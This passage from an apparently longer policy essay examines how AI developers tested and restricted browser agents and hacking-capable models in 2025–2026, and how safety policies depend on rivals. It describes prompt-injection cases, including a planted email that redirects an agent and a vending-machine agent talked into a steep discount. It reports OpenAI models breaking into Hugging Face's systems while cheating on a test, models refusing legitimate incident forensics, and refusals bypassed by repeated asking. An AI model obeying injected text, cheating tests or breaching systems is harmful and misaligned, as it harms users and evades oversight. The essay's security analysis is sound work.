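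OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained by trial and error to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which simulates what the agent would do and returns the agent's full reasoning. The attacker then revises its attempt, several times if necessary. OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because they can't see that reasoning.

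In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI used the attacker's discoveries to train a more resistant agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

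OpenAI announced this improvement on December 22, 2025, 62 days after the launch of Atlas. An internal system produced the attack, and OpenAI gave no indication that finding it required a public launch. With another two months of testing, the first Atlas users might have started with the stronger agent. The company has since extended the approach by using GPT-Red, an automated attacker it disclosed in July 2026, to train GPT-5.6. The aim is to find weaknesses before they reach users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) quoted OpenAI's admission that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's attacks.

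However, a developer that waited for a complete solution would probably never launch its agent. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams that target people. Attackers will also keep improving. A developer can reasonably wait until its agent reaches a certain level of resistance, but it has to choose that level and find a test that measures it. Anthropic has repeatedly replaced its tests because they had become too easy for its models.

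Limited deployment can also show a company things that attack tests don't, such as how often a safeguard interrupts users unnecessarily. Operator had a monitor that paused the agent when a page looked suspicious. In a test, it caught 99 percent of 77 injection attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, if a task takes 50 screens and the errors are independent, the monitor will needlessly interrupt about 15 percent of tasks. Users who get that many false warnings may start to dismiss real ones. A company can't learn how long people's tasks are or how they react to warnings without having users.

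A release also lets researchers the company didn't hire, such as Rehberger, test the product. But the company can get some of this testing without a launch. OpenAI had outside testers from 20 countries attack Operator before its release, and after one session it raised the monitor's detection rate from 79 to 99 percent in a day. In 2026 Anthropic paid prizes to experts who broke into its own and rivals' models during a one-week contest.

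ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released six months after Operator, resisted some attacks better than Operator did and others worse. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the latest version of Operator. But when the attack tried to make the agent fetch private data, it resisted only 67 percent of the time, down from 75 percent. These tests covered only the model, without monitors and confirmations. Still, if customer use had been the main source of resistance to attacks, one would expect a more even improvement.

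OpenAI's lessons from Atlas may have been more about usefulness. When the company retired the browser, its employee James Sun, quoted in *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas*, thanked users for teaching it how agents could help people browse and work. He wrote that the new products built on those lessons.

Most of the documented security gains came from companies using people and programs to attack their own agents. That work takes time, so a delay can produce better defenses if the developer spends it on such attacks. A small pilot, itself a form of restraint, also shows how people use the product while exposing few of them to risk. The argument about learning from deployment supports a pilot with 1,000 users much better than a free worldwide launch.

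A developer that waits can also learn from a rival that launches first. Sahib wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several recommendations in Atlas that Brave had developed by examining Comet. If he is right, Comet's users bore some of the risk involved in learning how to protect Atlas's users.

### Which safeguards spread

Sahib has a stake in his work being seen as influential, and some of Brave's advice was not new to OpenAI. In August 2025, Brave recommended that agents always ask before sending an email, which OpenAI's Operator had been doing since January. The option to run the agent in Atlas logged out is more likely to reflect Brave's influence. Brave had questioned why an agent should be able to reach every logged-in account just to summarize a web page.

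Confirmation steps became common among the large developers. Operator had them in January 2025 and Claude for Chrome in August, and Atlas kept them in October. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* observed that OpenAI and Anthropic relied on users for much the same main defense. It is hard to say whether one company copied another, since asking before a purchase is an obvious idea. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported that Microsoft was using a similar combination of prevention, detection and limits on damage.

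Anthropic and OpenAI had identified the same danger but handled risky websites differently. In its pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from whole categories of sites, including financial services and pirated content. OpenAI let its agent visit financial sites if the user was watching.

Some of these limits have since loosened. ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, in 89 percent of tests, compared with 98 percent for the latest version of Operator. With the general release of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic stopped requiring a person to approve every action. A classifier now compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Brave had recommended an independent check of this kind a year earlier. The classifier may well be safer than asking a person who has already approved 30 actions that day, and Anthropic's low rates with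 it support this. But the change also shows that Anthropic, which helped establish confirmation as a standard, kept it only temporarily.

The practice of publishing attack rates spread more slowly. OpenAI published figures for Operator in January 2025, and Anthropic followed with figures for its pilot. By February 2026, Anthropic was breaking its rates down by type of task and number of attempts. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found no comparable figures from Google. Meta had published a rate for its protective software on a public test, but none for a finished product.

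In August 2026 OpenAI added new results for GPT-5.6. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 2.94 to 3.77 percent of the time, depending on the model version, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI also reported that GPT-Red persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents. Competition may explain the new openness just as well as Anthropic's example does, because a company that sells agents to businesses has to answer their questions about security.

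A rate published for the safest version of a product can mislead customers who use a different version. VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic's 0.5 percent rate for Opus 4.8 applied to its own products, and that a business building an agent on the model alone doesn't automatically get the same safeguards. This difference matters for displacement because some startups' agents run on the large labs' models. Those startups' customers get the resistance that a lab trains into its model, but not a monitor that the lab adds to its own browser extension.

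### Employers and websites

Some organizations decided not to rely on developers. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being. Several technology companies barred employees from using OpenClaw on work computers in early 2026. Unlike one developer's restraint, an employer's ban can cover every agent at once. If an employer blocks both Atlas and Comet, employees can't switch from one to the other at work, although they can still use either at home.

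Developers gave employers some control as well. When OpenAI launched Atlas, companies on its Enterprise plan got it only if an administrator turned it on. Anthropic lets administrators restrict Claude in Chrome to approved websites. These settings help the employers who use them, but they don't stop an employee from installing a different agent on an unmanaged computer.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop Comet from shopping in customers' accounts on its site, and accused the company of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Amazon cited security, but it also sells advertising aimed at human shoppers and has its own shopping assistant. A large store that blocks a careless agent for commercial reasons can still protect the agent's users, at least while they shop there.

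## Models skilled at hacking: Mythos Preview and the time it gave defenders

Unlike a browser agent, which mostly endangers the person using it, a model skilled at hacking endangers people who have never used it. But it can also protect them. A software company can find and repair its flaws with the same model an attacker would use to break in, whereas a bank can't stop voice-cloning fraud by cloning voices itself. Restraint can therefore create a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before it is widely available. Anthropic tried to create one on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations.

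### What Anthropic withheld

Breaking into a program usually starts with a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that an attacker can use. For example, a program might set aside room for 32 characters but never check the length of the text it receives, so longer text spills into neighboring memory. The attacker then needs an exploit, an input that uses the mistake to do what he wants, such as running his own code on the machine. A programmer who finds the mistake can usually fix it without writing an exploit.

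Mythos Preview could find software flaws and turn them into attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

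*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic more than its ability to find bugs, and was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited access. Anthropic reported that, on a set of flaws in Firefox, its latest public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

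Anthropic called the restricted program Project Glasswing. Eleven organizations joined it at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software got access. Participants could search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security. In June it invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

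Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, said the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. He expected rivals to match it in six to 18 months (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*).

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Other skeptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April. It did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and its public launch had not led to a catastrophe.

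The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The uncertainty is wide, at three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the two models had looked equal because some testers used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

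Those tests mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws, and the evidence on finding them is much less clear. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw may be much easier than searching a whole operating system for it.

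Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Glasswing also brought money and attention, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview would be at finding flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves people from having to check.

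So Anthropic had a clear lead in exploiting flaws, but perhaps not in finding them. If anything, that makes the restriction look better, because defenders outside the program could do much of their work with public models. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy.

### When rivals caught up

Axios reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model in April and planned to offer it only to a small group of companies through its existing Trusted Access for Cyber program. An attacker who couldn't get into either company's program couldn't use OpenAI's restricted model as a substitute for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was open to the public, but it was weaker at exploits than Mythos Preview.

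The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, measured the difference with ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and scores points for each step it takes toward control of the machine. Mythos Preview got 57.2 percent of the points and GPT-5.5 got 40.7 percent, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a different set of hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5 percent to Mythos Preview's 65.6 percent.

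Anthropic itself soon offered the public a similar model. On May 22 it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview. It was evidently satisfied with its safeguards by June, when it launched Fable 5, a safer version for the public, and Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The US government was less confident and forced the company to take Fable 5 and Mythos offline that month, but relented weeks later, according to The Record. OpenAI limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, because of similar fears about misuse, Cyber Security News reported.

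These are all hosted models. A criminal who wants to avoid monitoring needs an open-weight model, so how long defenders keep their head start depends largely on when one that is good enough at hacking appears.

### How far behind the open-weight models were

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, published the most detailed measurement, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

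AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen required only a technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years in security, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight suited an expert. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

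AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it was new.

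AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results, because it has fewer networks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company.

Overall, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It may have slightly underrated the open models, since it didn't adjust its setup to improve their performance.

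The open models were much cheaper to run. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM $6.12. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with an open model, which might partly make up for its lower skill. Safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

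AISI's result compares open models with closed ones from before April. It does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that month. AISI warned against inferences such as adding 4 to 7 months to April 7 and concluding that an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview was due between early August and early November.

### GLM-5.2 and the claims of parity

CAISI's assessment, also from July, closely matched AISI's. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out on June 16, and about as good as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score.

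Some press reports had been far more dramatic. Sivesind (2026), in *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*, relied partly on a test by the security company Semgrep. The test covered one common website flaw, which lets a user see someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on a measure that rewards finding flaws and penalizes false alarms. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, scored 37 and 28 percent in two configurations, and Semgrep's own system scored 53 to 61 percent, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. In a second test, by the company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 puzzles, while Claude Opus solved 35 using Graphistry's software.

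These scores compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Code and Claude Opus, not with Mythos Preview, and they depend heavily on the software around the model. Sivesind's claim was only about finding bugs, and it may be roughly right, since Mythos Preview's advantage at finding them is uncertain. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its ability to develop exploits, and GLM-5.2 was far worse at that.

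Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry's researchers also suspected Z.ai of training GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If the suspicion is right, selling a model helps a developer's rivals build a substitute, and withholding it lengthens the developer's lead, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't query.

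### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next open-weight model, Kimi K3, came within weeks. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, offered it on its own servers on July 16 and has since released the weights, TechInformed reported. The British and American institutes tested it together and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best American models. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench it never managed to run code of its choice, which the best models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

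However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. The best closed models now succeed in six or seven attempts out of ten, but the difference may not matter much to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that its hacking skill developed faster than the company expected during further training. The ExploitBench scores show how quickly the gap to Mythos Preview narrowed:

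| Released in 2026 | Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 57.2% | CAISI |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Public, hosted | 40.7% | CAISI |
| June | Fable 5 | Public, hosted | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21.4% | CAISI |
| July | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Partners, then open-weight | 54.4% | Z.ai |

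Z.ai's figures are somewhat generous because it counts everything a model achieved in any of three rounds. Its method gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4 percent, three points higher than CAISI's. Even so, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on a test of the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights became available about 20 weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

Broader tests are less alarming. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 flaws, GLM-5.3 exploited 105 within two hours, compared with 181 for Fable 5 and 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 did beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, with 84.5 percent against 83.8, but all eight models that Z.ai listed scored between 77 and 85 percent,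 and Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated.

By September, anyone could download a model that approached Mythos Preview at some kinds of exploit but probably fell short of it overall. Closed models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike it, has no deliberately planted way in. Defenders who had prepared for Mythos Preview's level of skill already had to prepare for a higher one.

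### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs are harder to count, but the big software companies seem to have made a lot of them. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. In July, 21 notable organizations entered about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities in the public catalog of known flaws, roughly five times the monthly record from before April (Epoch AI, 2026). Companies usually publish such an entry when they have a fix. Part of the rise may have come from more people looking for bugs, with whatever model they had.

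Open-source software did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and sent its findings to their maintainers, many of them volunteers. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, it had reported 5,087, of which 629 had patches (Anthropic, 2026, current dashboard). The patched share rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

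Anthropic's models had also found many more possible flaws that the company had not reported. They had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376, confirming 94 percent of those. People have to reproduce each flaw, write it up and design a fix. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

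Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger in September and found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check the ledger. Anthropic admits that it probably misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them.

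Garrity also noticed that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. This matters for the length of the window because other people were evidently finding the same bugs, and an attacker who found one would not tell the maintainer.

### From a patch to protection

Access to Mythos Preview makes an organization safer only after someone uses the model to find a flaw, confirms the flaw and writes a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs it. Anthropic's dashboard shows how many patches maintainers have released, with a warning that users may not have installed them. Nobody seems to have published how many users have done so.

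A patch can even help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much harm comes from publicly known flaws that many users haven't fixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview published patches to see how fast it could turn them into attacks, and it produced its first demonstration exploit for a Windows flaw within 31 minutes (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recently revised its deadlines for fixing flaws, and the shortest is three days.

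Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave partners time to look for flaws before attackers had the model. It also gave some protection to people who were slow to install patches, because attackers still had to write their own exploits. That protection fades as open-weight models get better at writing exploits for patched flaws. ExploitBench tests roughly this skill, since it gives a model the patch, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on it as GLM-5.2.

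The US government tried to speed up repairs with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports that CISA runs with the Treasury Department. Companies and researchers submit flaws, and it checks them, ranks them by urgency and shares them securely with people who can fix them. That could relieve the shortage of people to sort reports, which Anthropic had identified as the main bottleneck. But Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and at its launch the government had not explained which agency would oversee daily operations, according to SC Media. Companies also have to trust it with details of unfixed flaws, as GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* noted in August. It also doesn't help with users who don't install patches.

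There is little sign of a wave of attacks in the first half of 2026. Attackers were known to have used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws (Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). The security company Recorded Future (2026) concluded that attackers mostly used AI to improve methods they already had. This evidence fits equally well with restraint having worked and with the danger having been smaller than Anthropic thought. It also comes from a period before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 existed.

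The autumn was harder, with so many critical flaws made public in October, including one in the programming platform GitLab, that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), who has long argued for open models, described it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He also thought the strain on security teams might be a sign that the system was working, since people were trying to patch the internet. We can't tell from a rush of disclosures alone whether attackers or defenders found the flaws first.

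### The Hugging Face response

Restrictions on hacking can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Both refused, because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

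Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this cut work that usually takes days to hours, and kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, but it added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to set up a capable model on their own hardware before they need one.

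This is also displacement, but here the user who switched was a defender. The restriction delayed Hugging Face somewhat, and would have delayed it much longer without a substitute. The same permissiveness also helps attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that required it to build an exploit. In August the security company Dream reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

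A developer can reduce this problem by checking who its customers are. By May, Anthropic had a program that let verified security professionals work without some of its safeguards. In October it expanded the program to three levels of access, which include its most capable models, and Glasswing's members moved into one of them. Such a program works well for people who apply in advance, but a company that discovers an intruder over a weekend and has never applied will still run into the safeguards.

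### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai's rollout of GLM-5.3 looked a lot like Glasswing. The company gave the model to selected security partners first and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 projects, much like the ledger Anthropic had started in May.

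Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI governance organization Concordia AI, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay resembles Glasswing, so Anthropic's example probably had some influence. But Z.ai had other reasons to look careful. The US government was considering rules for open-source models, and warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it, a complaint OpenAI's critics had made about GPT-2.

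OpenAI's restrictions are weaker evidence that Anthropic set a norm, because OpenAI already had its Trusted Access program when Anthropic announced Glasswing. Moonshot is a counterexample, since it released Kimi K3's weights even though the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks in the British and American tests.

Z.ai's partners had very little time. In Anthropic's program, a single serious bug took an average of two weeks to patch, not counting the time users need to install the patch. Stability AI had also given researchers about two weeks with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

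Z.ai did release the weights, having already acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organizations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploits. GLM-5.3's license lets Z.ai review only certain very large businesses that host the model for others, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Everyone else can use it more or less freely, and Hugging Face's counter showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

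## Promises to pause: safety policies that depend on rivals, and OpenAI's delay of Astra

Anthropic and Z.ai restricted hacking models they had already built. Some developers have also made promises about models that don't exist yet. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Both policies name dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has one. If a model gains such a capability before the safeguards are ready, the company has to stop to keep its promise.

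Stopping while rivals carry on puts a developer at a disadvantage. Several safety policies therefore contain a *competitor clause*, which makes a company's commitments depend on what its rivals do. However, in August 2026 OpenAI slowed down over a model called Astra while its rivals kept going.

### Competitor clauses at three companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival has been careless. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once had a similar exception but has worked quite differently since February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the vaguest clause about rivals of the three.

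| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the company may or must do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards in that area, but must stay more protective than the rival | The change itself, and information showing that it is still more protective |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its required safeguards | The overall level of risk, along with a case to the US government for regulation |
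| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safety measures | Must delay if its own safety measures fall short | A comparison with rivals, if it relies on their risks to justify going ahead |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | May decide not to adopt its own | Nothing specific to the clause |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has a model at one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the clause applies when a rival releases such a model, but the framework also covers a rival that has only developed one. Outsiders would find it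 very hard to check a claim about another company's unreleased model.

Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers rivals' conduct whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, by weighing "the baseline risk from other deployments." The conditions of the competitor clause don't apply to that judgment, so OpenAI could accept somewhat weaker safeguards without announcing that it had lowered them.

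PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original, simpler promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the promise covered deployment as well as development. Anthropic now says its old policy applied regardless of what other developers did, but that isn't quite accurate, because from October 2024 a footnote allowed the exception in the table.

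Under the February 2026 version, by contrast, good conduct by rivals can add to Anthropic's duties. Its promises to delay cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic must delay such a model if it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and its own measures are worse than theirs. If a rival only introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but does not promise a delay.

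Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation people worry about most. After readers asked for clearer language, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but that isn't a promise to do so.

If Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain its reasoning in a public report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

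The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses differ most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is often the case. OpenAI's competitor clause requires it to keep its safeguards if it can't establish that a rival is careless, while Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't establish that its rivals are careful or far behind. This difference probably matters more in practice than the length of either company's list of conditions.

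### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's main reason was a version of the argument that someone else will ship the capability anyway. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful companies would also lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy, because both require access to leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

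The argument depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stops for three weeks can still study leading models when it resumes, but one that stops for two years probably can't. Anthropic had reason to expect a long pause, because if no company could build the required safeguards alone, waiting for them would in effect mean stopping until governments stepped in. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it explained that the safeguards for its higher danger levels might be impossible for a single company to build. It cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND considered this level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

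Anthropic could have kept the promise but defined the safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with rivals. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had done so. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

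Anthropic's old policy had some effect before the company rewrote it. To comply, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the required safeguards in May 2025 and says they did not cost too much. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish broadly similar ones within months. That is plausible, though the British government was also pressing AI companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Later laws in California and New York required leading developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's example may well have helped spread written policies, but there is no sign that it led a rival to promise an unconditional pause.

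### Whether the least careful developer sets the standard

Competitor clauses can let the least careful company lower other companies' safety standards. Suppose a careful developer's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a reckless rival's stop 40 percent. If the clause only requires the careful developer to stay ahead of the rival, it could drop to 41 percent, and a third company with the same clause could then do the same. Both would have lowered their standards without being persuaded that lower standards were right.

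OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent so large a drop. But it tests marginal risk, so it becomes easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous.

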